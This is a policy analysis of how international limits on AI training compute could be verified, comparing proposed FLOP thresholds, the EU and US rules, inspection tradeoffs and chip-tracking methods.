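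During the Cold War, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place in the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983. American officials later concluded that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. Negotiators then designed more limited inspections before reaching the 1987 treaty.

The cases show convincingly that the tradeoff can prevent agreement. They are weaker evidence that it usually does, since Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and a government that dislikes a limit can use military secrets as a pretext, just as it can use poor verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter article written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) judges that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control") makes a similar argument about military AI. Coe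 and Vaynman argue that domestic politics is so difficult mainly because the tradeoff is severe, since neither side will accept monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's sceptics. That is plausible for governments that want a limit, but not for those that would refuse one even if inspections were harmless.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology help predict how severe the tradeoff will be. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an outside observer can tell a prohibited use from a permitted one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use. When distinguishability is low, monitors need more access.

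Integration is how closely a technology is tied to other military and civilian work that inspection would expose. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. An inspector at a drone factory may learn about many military and commercial products, while one at a nuclear reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. The more integrated a technology is, the less access states can safely give inspectors.

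Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies on both features and examined the attempts to control them. Some technologies changed over time, so there were 29 cases in all.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few monitoring problems |
| Low | Low | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Agreements in several cases, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections |
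| High | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many agreements, monitored from outside or through restricted inspections |
| Low | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | Almost no agreements, and the biological convention has no inspections |

Satellites moved from the most favourable group to the least favourable. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also damage it, and armies and companies had begun to rely on satellites. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which never produced an agreement, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

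A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the fact that armies had moved the missiles into underground silos while civilian rockets still used open launch pads. Both changes probably helped. The second suggests that states can make a technology easier to monitor by changing how they deploy it, as well as by improving their sensors.

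### Where AI data centres fit

AI data centres are easy to see, but a site looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. Inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 intermediate-range missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that a model's code and parameters emit no comparable signal of how it will behave.

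Data centres are also highly integrated, so a single cluster can serve commercial products, scientific research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check that a training run had stayed below a threshold, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) writes that the answers could also show a rival how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power, which sites support national security and how a leading AI company organises its training.

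Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI systems to fail because AI will be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They recommend rules on behaviour instead, although other states could then respond only after a violation had done its damage. This is a serious warning for anyone drafting a compute limit, but their study did not test one. It covered complete weapons and their delivery vehicles, and excluded components such as microprocessors. They say most of the excluded technologies would also rank as hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

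Drafters of a compute agreement can partly choose how easy violations will be to distinguish from permitted activity. A compute cap makes this much easier than a ban on large training runs does, because monitors only have to count chips rather than tell training from inference on identical chips. The cap helps less with integration, since monitors may still have to count chips in a hall where other chips are doing secret work.

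### Blunt and fine-grained rules

Harack and colleagues compare blunt and fine-grained rules. The parties need little sensitive information to check a blunt rule, such as a compute cap. But such a rule hampers permitted work, and it may hinder the development of large models without preventing it, since a developer can run fewer chips for longer. A fine-grained rule can ban the training of large models outright and leave other work alone, but monitors then need deeper access to the computing itself.

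Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. They think off-chip equipment, such as monitoring devices on network connections, could be ready sooner than new security features inside the chips. If they are right, a government that wants a limit now has a stronger reason to choose a blunt rule than a government that can wait. It could also adopt a blunt rule first and replace it with a narrower one once fine-grained verification works, if the agreement allows it.

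Narrower access might reduce the intrusion. IPG-Journal suggests that states would only have to submit the models and datasets most likely to create security risks, just as Russia and the United States opened only part of their nuclear arsenals to inspection. This would keep inspectors out of most ordinary AI work. But each state would choose which models to submit, so inspectors would learn nothing about a dangerous model that a state withheld. The parties would still need a way to find undeclared training, which would bring back much of the intrusion.

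### Comparing the costs

A broad prohibition can sometimes avoid the tradeoff between transparency and security, but only by giving up activity that a narrower one would permit. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military. Monitors would not have had to tell an army lorry from a delivery lorry, and spies might have detected violations without inspections. But the states would have lost the economic value of civilian vehicles. Coe and Vaynman do not include such deals in their model and say they need further research.

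A simple sum can show what drafters would have to compare. The following is an invented illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary points rather than estimates:

cost of a rule = permitted activity lost + intrusion + (1 − detection rate) × harm

Suppose an undetected violation would cause 100 points of harm. A narrow rule bans only large training runs. It causes 5 points of harm through lost activity and 30 through intrusion, and monitors detect 60% of violations. A broad rule caps the number of chips. It causes 40 points of harm through lost activity but only 5 through intrusion, and monitors detect 90% of violations.

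Narrow rule: 5 + 30 + 0.4 × 100 = 75

Broad rule: 40 + 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 55

With these numbers the broad rule is better, although it stops eight times as much permitted activity. The narrow rule becomes better once the activity the broad rule forbids is worth more than 60 points.

The better rule also depends on how much harm an undetected violation would cause. If that harm is only 20 points, the total loss is 43 points under the narrow rule and 47 under the broad rule. The totals are equal when the harm is about 33 points. States have sometimes accepted weak verification when they expected violations to do little harm. Harack and colleagues note that the great powers agreed to a biological weapons ban without inspections partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

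People who disagree about limits on AI may therefore agree about the cost of monitoring but disagree about the value of the restricted activity and the harm it could cause. Better monitoring tools would not settle that disagreement. NIPP, an American defence-policy institute, argues that rules built on counting and capping weapons do not suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over compute itself. Anyone who accepts this will put a high value on the activity that a cap would stop. Scher and colleagues, who fear an irreversible catastrophe, would estimate the harm to be far higher.

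The sum leaves out deterrence because it assumes that someone will attempt a violation. A 60% chance of detection might persuade a state not to try. If it did, and the broad rule deterred violations too, the expected harm would be zero under both rules. The narrow rule's total would then be 35 points and the broad rule's 45. This would reverse the result, so a drafter needs to know how strongly each party is tempted to cheat as well as how many violations monitors would catch.

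The sum also combines costs that fall on different parties. A cap of one million H100-equivalents would not constrain a state that never expected to own that many, but would severely constrain one with several large AI companies. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are also less dangerous for an open society where civilian firms own the relevant sites than for a secretive state where the army runs them. Each government would weigh its own costs and benefits, and either could refuse the rule with the lowest total cost. Concessions on other matters might compensate the state that loses out, but they cannot help if inspection would reveal enough to make the agreement unsafe. The sum allows a large enough benefit to outweigh any intrusion, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model no state will accept intrusion above a certain level.

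Detection helps only if it comes early enough and the rule covers the harm. Monitors who discover a banned training run after the developer has copied the finished model can no longer prevent it. A chip cap also permits dangerous training on the chips that remain legal, so a 90% chance of detecting extra chips does not mean a 90% chance of preventing the harm. The invented calculation therefore probably overstates the benefit of the broad rule.

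### Separating compliance from secrets

Better technology could make narrow rules easier to verify by providing more information with less intrusion. Coe and Vaynman expect improved sensors to help states monitor each other without inspections. But Daley argues that the tools that detect violations can also extract more secrets from the data that states provide to prove compliance.

Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. Each report might reveal little, but a series could show how often a company runs experiments. Records of broken or idle chips could show how reliable a country's computing supply is. A rival could combine such data with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. It could also store the data until more capable AI systems could analyse it, so a state has to consider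 what its reports might reveal years later.

Daley describes how fear of spying could weaken an agreement. A state that fears its data will be analyzed for spying provides less of it, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more thorough checks, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring tools can strengthen both the demand and the fear.

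His main remedy is to design monitoring so that the parties can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, a property he calls filterability. Before the agreement took effect, experts would test what the monitoring could reveal, including through repeated questions and when combined with other data. The rules would limit how long monitors could keep information. The inspected state could also check what they had collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise that they would ignore its secrets.

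The missile inspections offer a modest precedent, because the sensor chosen for them could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of a permitted one. Compute limits are harder to check this way, because the evidence that a training run is small enough may be in the same records that show how the company trains its models. Daley cites research that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture that such methods would withstand a hostile state. He also concedes that no filter can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources, and hopes only to slow the cycle of suspicion.

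A neutral monitor could help by receiving the data and reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the tradeoff in principle, but both sides would have to trust that the monitor was impartial and free of spies. Spies infiltrated the inspections in Iraq, which shows why a state might doubt that.

Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, a simpler precaution that requires no agreement. This would reduce what inspectors could learn about things unrelated to the chips, though it would not help them tell what the chips are computing. It would lower the security risk of inspection under both narrow and broad rules, and it is much easier to do before a data centre is built than afterwards.

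## What do current proposals and rules restrict, and what must be checked for each?

Governments that had agreed on how much inspection to accept would still have to choose a compute threshold. The published proposals would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The European Union and the United States already have rules with compute thresholds, but neither bans a training run because of its size.

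### The proposed thresholds

Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey specify a compute threshold: Scher and colleagues' agreement, Aguirre's essay, and two proposals from 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The draft treaty mentioned earlier, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same main thresholds as Scher and colleagues' agreement and sets a lower limit for post-training.

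The figures below for Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The last column shows how many H100s, at 40% utilisation, would reach each training ban's compute threshold within a year.

| Proposal | Would ban | Would license or monitor | H100s that reach the training ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, with the draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Training above 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | About 80 |
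| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above 10^25 FLOP | No lower threshold | About 800 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training above 10^27 FLOP; speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s | Training above 10^25 FLOP; speeds above 10^17 FLOP/s | About 80,000 |
| Aguirre | Training above 10^27 FLOP; speeds above 10^20 FLOP/s | Training above 10^25 FLOP; speeds above 10^18 FLOP/s | About 80,000 |

Two of the four proposals would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP and the other two would require a licence for them, so the proposals disagree less than a comparison of their bans alone suggests. They differ mainly over whether an authority could issue such licences competently. Scher and colleagues think it could not, because in their judgement nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue human aims. A supporter of licensing has to believe that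 an authority could tell an acceptable run from a dangerous one at least up to 10^27 FLOP.

These proposals would have treated the same training run very differently. According to Meta, pre-training Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 38 times the compute allowed under Scher and colleagues' ban and almost four times the compute allowed under Al Ramiah and colleagues'. Under *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's scheme, Meta would have needed a licence, but could have used 26 times as much compute before reaching the ban.

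A limit of 10^27 FLOP would still constrain the largest developers. OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running at 40% utilisation, they could in theory have reached the limit in about 17 days if the company had used them all for one job. Bans with thresholds this high would mostly limit how much further companies could go, whereas those with low thresholds would stop companies from repeating what they have already done.

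### Reasons for the numbers

Scher and colleagues give the fullest defence of a particular threshold. They argue that the scale at which training becomes dangerous is uncertain, which supports a low threshold but does not favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25.

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would start slightly below the compute used for two capable models that anyone can download. Under the agreement, people could keep using both models, but nobody could train a replacement on the same scale.

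Someone could use the same two models to argue for a slightly higher limit, since their release has not led to any known catastrophe. Scher and colleagues answer that algorithms and data keep improving, so by the time an agreement took effect, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model than it does today, perhaps much more capable. A threshold with no margin below current models would therefore be too high from the start. The argument is reasonable, but it also means that 10^24 would not remain the right limit for long.

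The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls its numbers best guesses that need further study. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents is twice what the book describes as clearly safe, though its drafters think 16 is probably still safe "for some time yet". The treaty also makes the numbers easy to change. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for up to 30 days, after which the executive council would have to approve the change.

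The treaty would also require developers to count either the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever was higher. A run of 1.5 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers would therefore break the limit, even though each operation is simpler than a 16-bit one. Without this rule, developers could fit larger runs under the limit by switching to shorter numbers.

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre propose the same limit on the size of a run but different limits on its speed. If their speed limits apply to the rated speed of a cluster, *A Narrow Path* would allow about 10,000 H100s and Aguirre about 100,000. At 40% utilisation, the smaller cluster would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP and the larger one about nine and a half months. Few developers would wait eight years for a model, so the speed limit would be the main constraint in *A Narrow Path*, whereas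 Aguirre's two limits would constrain developers to a more similar degree.

### How the thresholds fit together

Scher and colleagues' limit on clusters is meant to keep unmonitored hardware too slow to break the training ban. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and in that time the chips might break down, or the owner might sell them or attract attention. But the same chips would reach the 10^23 limit on post-training in six months and the 10^22 reporting threshold in 18 days. A single H100 could reach the reporting threshold in under ten months.

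The cluster rule therefore protects the main ban much better than the lower thresholds. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* forbids owners of small clusters from using them for banned training and asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales, but no inspector would be present. This gap matters more because the treaty's definition of post-training includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Someone with 16 chips could download such a model and break the limit by training it further for half a year.

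It is also hard to define a single run. Suppose a developer post-trains a model with 6 × 10^22 FLOP, stops, and later does the same again. Each run stays below the limit, but the total exceeds it. A treaty's limit would need to apply to the total of all the training a model has received, and monitors would need a reliable history of the model.

The draft treaty requires a developer's government to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts. The report would include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and inspectors would get supervised access to the data. The developer could proceed if the international agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend that period. The agency could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities.

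The ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP is less absolute in the draft treaty than in Scher and colleagues' summary of their scheme. Two-thirds of the executive council could authorise larger runs for safety testing, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that the agency's head judged safe. These exceptions would narrow the rule and spare valuable work, but inspectors would also have to confirm that each exempted run was really for its approved use, such as a self-driving car.

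### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can also try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

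Al Ramiah and colleagues use the same threshold as the European rule, 10^25 FLOP, for a ban, so the two rules cover roughly the same training runs but differ in strictness. If that threshold is too low, the European rule would cause unnecessary testing and paperwork, whereas the ban would prevent the model from being built. If it is too high, the Commission could still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but a ban with a fixed threshold would not cover that model until the parties changed it.

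### The American rule of November 2026

The newest US rule restricts certain customers' access to hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs most US export controls, filed it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States already required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre, and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, presents the rule as a way to close that route. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's official replacement for "Artificial Intelligence", under a recent executive order.)

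A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, Macau or another listed country access to more than 12 million TPP. The threshold applies to a single site or to linked sites that share workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already in place if a data centre later starts renting them to such a company.

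TPP stands for total processing performance. It rates hardware by its speed and by the length of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The US threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s, or around 47 times the limit for unmonitored clusters in the draft treaty. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 38 days and 10^25 in a little over a year.

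The rule allows rentals above the threshold with a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider each application individually, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or videos. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

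A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end user is. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made. The exemption covers only this country licence, so under the official wording a US company's data centre in Malaysia would still come under the 12 million TPP rule if it rented enough computing to a Chinese firm.

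The customer rule covers a narrow set of customers but restricts a broad range of uses. It exempts recommender systems but otherwise treats training a frontier model and running a chatbot the same. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that the threshold is low enough to cover large inference services. In November 2026, it estimated that chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute and about a third of the compute suitable for training frontier models, though it describes these figures as illustrative.

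The exemption brings back the problem that the broad wording had mostly avoided, since a customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a model. ChinaTalk reports that the operator of the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The exemption applies only if the customer uses the computing exclusively for recommendations, and BIS must decide how to interpret and verify that condition. Chris McGuire warned on ChinaTalk's podcast that a generous interpretation could make the exemption an enormous loophole.

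BIS relies on companies to check their customers. The law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask questions, but a Chinese firm could still hide its identity by using an intermediary. It could also rent chips in the United States, since ChinaTalk reads the rule as not covering data centres there.

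The legal basis is less settled than the threshold. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no chips, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary.

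The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as Wiley Rein described in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the control on model parameters was also removed. To apply that control, officials would have needed to know how a company had trained a model, whereas the new threshold requires them to know who the customer is and how many chips it can use.

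### Four things to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verification of AI rules into four tasks. Two concern the work that a party declares, and two concern work that it might leave out:

- **Genuine declarations.** Monitors confirm that a developer produced its models and their outputs in the way it claims. If a company reports a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, they check that this run produced the model.
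- **Required properties.** Monitors confirm that the declared models, data and code meet the conditions of the rule, for instance that a model passed a test for help with biological weapons.
- **Known data centres.** Monitors confirm that the declared work accounts for all the computing at sites they know about. This includes compute accounting, which means checking that declared workloads add up to what the hardware could have done.
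- **Hidden capacity.** Monitors confirm that nobody has undeclared data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could break the rule.

Baker and colleagues leave to other research whether a rule that passes all four checks would prevent the harm.

A compute cap requires the least information about how chips are used, because monitors only have to count the declared chips and look for hidden ones. The speed limits in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay require similarly little if they apply to hardware, but monitors would also have to check how the chips are connected. Under Aguirre's limit, a hall with 150,000 H100s could contain two lawful clusters or one unlawful cluster.

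A ban on large training runs requires checks on both declared and undeclared work. Suppose a site with 1,000 H100s declares a single run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP over 30 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have done about 10^24 FLOP in that time. Some chips may have stood idle, or the developer may have secretly used the remaining 2 × 10^23 FLOP to post-train a model, which would be twice the compute permitted for post-training. Monitors would need evidence from the site to tell which happened.

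Accounting becomes much harder as sites grow. A site with 100,000 H100s could do about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, so a secret run of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, would use only 1% of its capacity. At that site, the range of utilisation that Meta measured for Llama 3 405B would mean a difference of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirteen times the threshold. Monitors could not rely on a typical utilisation figure, and Baker and colleagues list better estimates of utilisation among the unsolved research problems. If the ban started at 10^27 FLOP, the same uncertainty would be about 1% of the limit, and rough accounting might be enough.

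With licences and exemptions, an authority must also check for required properties. If it approves some runs above 10^25 FLOP and refuses others, it has to examine the model or its code as well as the size of the run. A flat ban prohibits every run above that threshold, so this examination isn't needed.

### Which rule needs which check

The table applies the four checks to each rule. The sizes in the last column assume that a violator would take a year, so one who took longer could use fewer chips.

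| Rule | Declared work is genuine | Models and code meet conditions | Use of known sites adds up | No hidden capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap, for comparison | No | No | No, only a count of chips | Yes |
| Training ban at 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Only for exemptions | Yes, very precisely at large sites | Yes, down to about 80 H100s |
| Post-training ban at 10^23 FLOP | Yes, with the model's history | Only for exemptions | Yes, even more precisely | Yes, down to about 8 H100s |
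| Reporting and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, down to a single H100 |
| Larger clusters only at monitored sites | No | No | No | Yes, above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Training ban at 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, down to about 800 H100s |
| Training ban at 10^27 FLOP (*A Narrow Path*, Aguirre) | Yes | No | Yes, but roughly | Yes, down to about 80,000 H100s |
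| Licences from 10^25 FLOP (*A Narrow Path*, Aguirre) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, down to about 800 H100s |
| Speed bans (*A Narrow Path*, Aguirre) | No | No | No, only chips and their connections | Yes, above about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s |
| Speed licences (*A Narrow Path*, Aguirre) | No | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence | Yes, above about 100 or 1,000 H100s |
| EU threshold at 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Not systematically | Not systematically |
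| US rule at 12 million TPP | Only for recommender systems | Depends on the licence | Only each customer's share | Hidden customers matter more than hidden chips |

The European rule needs fewer checks because the Commission can demand documents from a company, evaluate its model and fine it for lying. A treaty that set the same threshold for rival states would need all four checks if it also attached conditions to large models.

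The US rule fits the framework least well because it depends mainly on who uses the chips. A data centre can establish this from contracts and ownership records without learning what its customers compute. Only the recommender exemption requires evidence about the computation itself. Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used exported chips, it could replace some country-wide restrictions and let companies sell more of them. BIS has already created a small exemption based on use, but it does not yet have a reliable way to check it.

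Baker and colleagues study only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 90 days would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the thresholds at 10^25 FLOP and above fall roughly within the range they examined, while Scher and colleagues' thresholds mostly fall below it. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but this does not show that anyone could enforce a limit on 16 chips. Whether monitors could find such small sites depends on detection methods that work differently at each scale.

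Even for large-scale work, much of the verification technology does not exist in a form that rival states could trust. Baker and colleagues propose gathering technical evidence from security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Some of these security features are already common, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could defeat all three approaches until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work could begin sooner because states already use them for other purposes. Their effectiveness would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

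Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. The inspectors would first try to distinguish inference on existing models from training of new ones. Later, more precise controls built into the chips could allow more kinds of work with fewer inspections.

If monitors could not tell what some chips were doing, the parties could switch those chips off and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the reliable last resort at known sites, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility and monitors can easily confirm the result. A treaty could therefore adopt a narrow ban on training before the tools to verify it were ready. Until then, the ban would work like a broad one, because every chip whose use monitors could not verify would have to stay off.

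## Can outsiders count the chips and find the data centres?

Monitors can switch off a chip only if they know where it is, and limits on hardware depend almost entirely on this knowledge. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site and finding the chips that companies already own. They expect that governments could track new chips with today's supply chain, while finding existing ones becomes harder as sites get smaller.

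### New chips

Only a few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale.

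Under the proposed system, monitors would track each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system, and would halt production at any factory that monitors could not track. Hidden factories are not yet a serious worry, because a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret.

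Inspectors could also compare records from different companies. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip, for example, combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of HBM, according to Epoch AI. Suppose memory makers delivered eight million stacks for Blackwells and the packaging plant reported only 900,000 finished chips. Those chips would contain 7.2 million stacks, and inspectors would ask what had happened to the other 800,000. Some would have gone into defective units, so the plant would have to keep its scrap for inspectors to count.

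Once a chip is in a data centre, monitors need to know that it stays there. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech and a high-tech way to check. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras, and they could start immediately if the state let them in. Alternatively, servers in known places could send signals to the chips and time the responses. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server.

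This second method would need no visits and would reveal only a rough location. But each chip would have to prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge their tracking system to be technically sufficient, but they don't base this on a trial. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

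### What a production cap would need

A production cap would add a limit on total output to these factory inspections, and its drafters would have to choose a unit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as things that monitors can measure. The number of chips would be a poor unit, because manufacturers could still make each chip faster. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and will produce 5.9 million in 2026. The 2026 chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, or almost four H100s each.

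Monitors would also need to count chips at the factory instead of relying on sales, because a manufacturer could stay under a sales cap while stockpiling unsold chips. Most of the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* would miss such a stockpile, since they come from the revenue that vendors record on delivery.

A production cap slows growth in the number of AI chips but doesn't remove existing ones. AI chips typically last only a few years, so low production would eventually shrink the total, but a chip factory can keep producing for much longer. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* would therefore approve chip sales within member states by default, but not sales of manufacturing equipment. The concern is that a country could join the treaty, build its own chip industry and then withdraw.

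### Chinese production

China already has much of such an industry. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei depends on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that uses older lithography machines because US export controls restrict sales of the advanced ones. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make equivalent machines until after 2030.

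High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is Huawei's main bottleneck. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. But about half of Huawei's 2026 chips are a model that probably uses slower memory, so inspectors who watched only HBM would probably miss them.

Foreign parts have also reached Huawei despite export controls. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. A registry that began with finished chips would not have recorded these parts reaching Huawei.

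How much Huawei's output matters depends on the rule. A cap on world production that left Huawei out would miss a few per cent of new compute. But Huawei's output of 880,000 H100-equivalents is about 11,000 times the hardware needed to break a 10^24 FLOP training ban within a year. A strict agreement would therefore need inspectors in Chinese processor and memory factories.

China would also have to accept a limit while it is far behind in compute. In the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, China accounts for about 1.12 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. A global freeze on production would roughly preserve that gap, which gives the Chinese government an obvious reason to refuse. Separate caps for each state could be more acceptable to China but would require much larger sacrifices from the United States.

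### Chips already sold

Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as a count of frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them. Excluding the Chinese share, the remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

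Inspectors could cover most of the world's AI compute by starting with five companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025. However, these figures come from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and nobody has checked them by counting chips. Epoch AI also leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so its figures may assign some chips in China to owners elsewhere.

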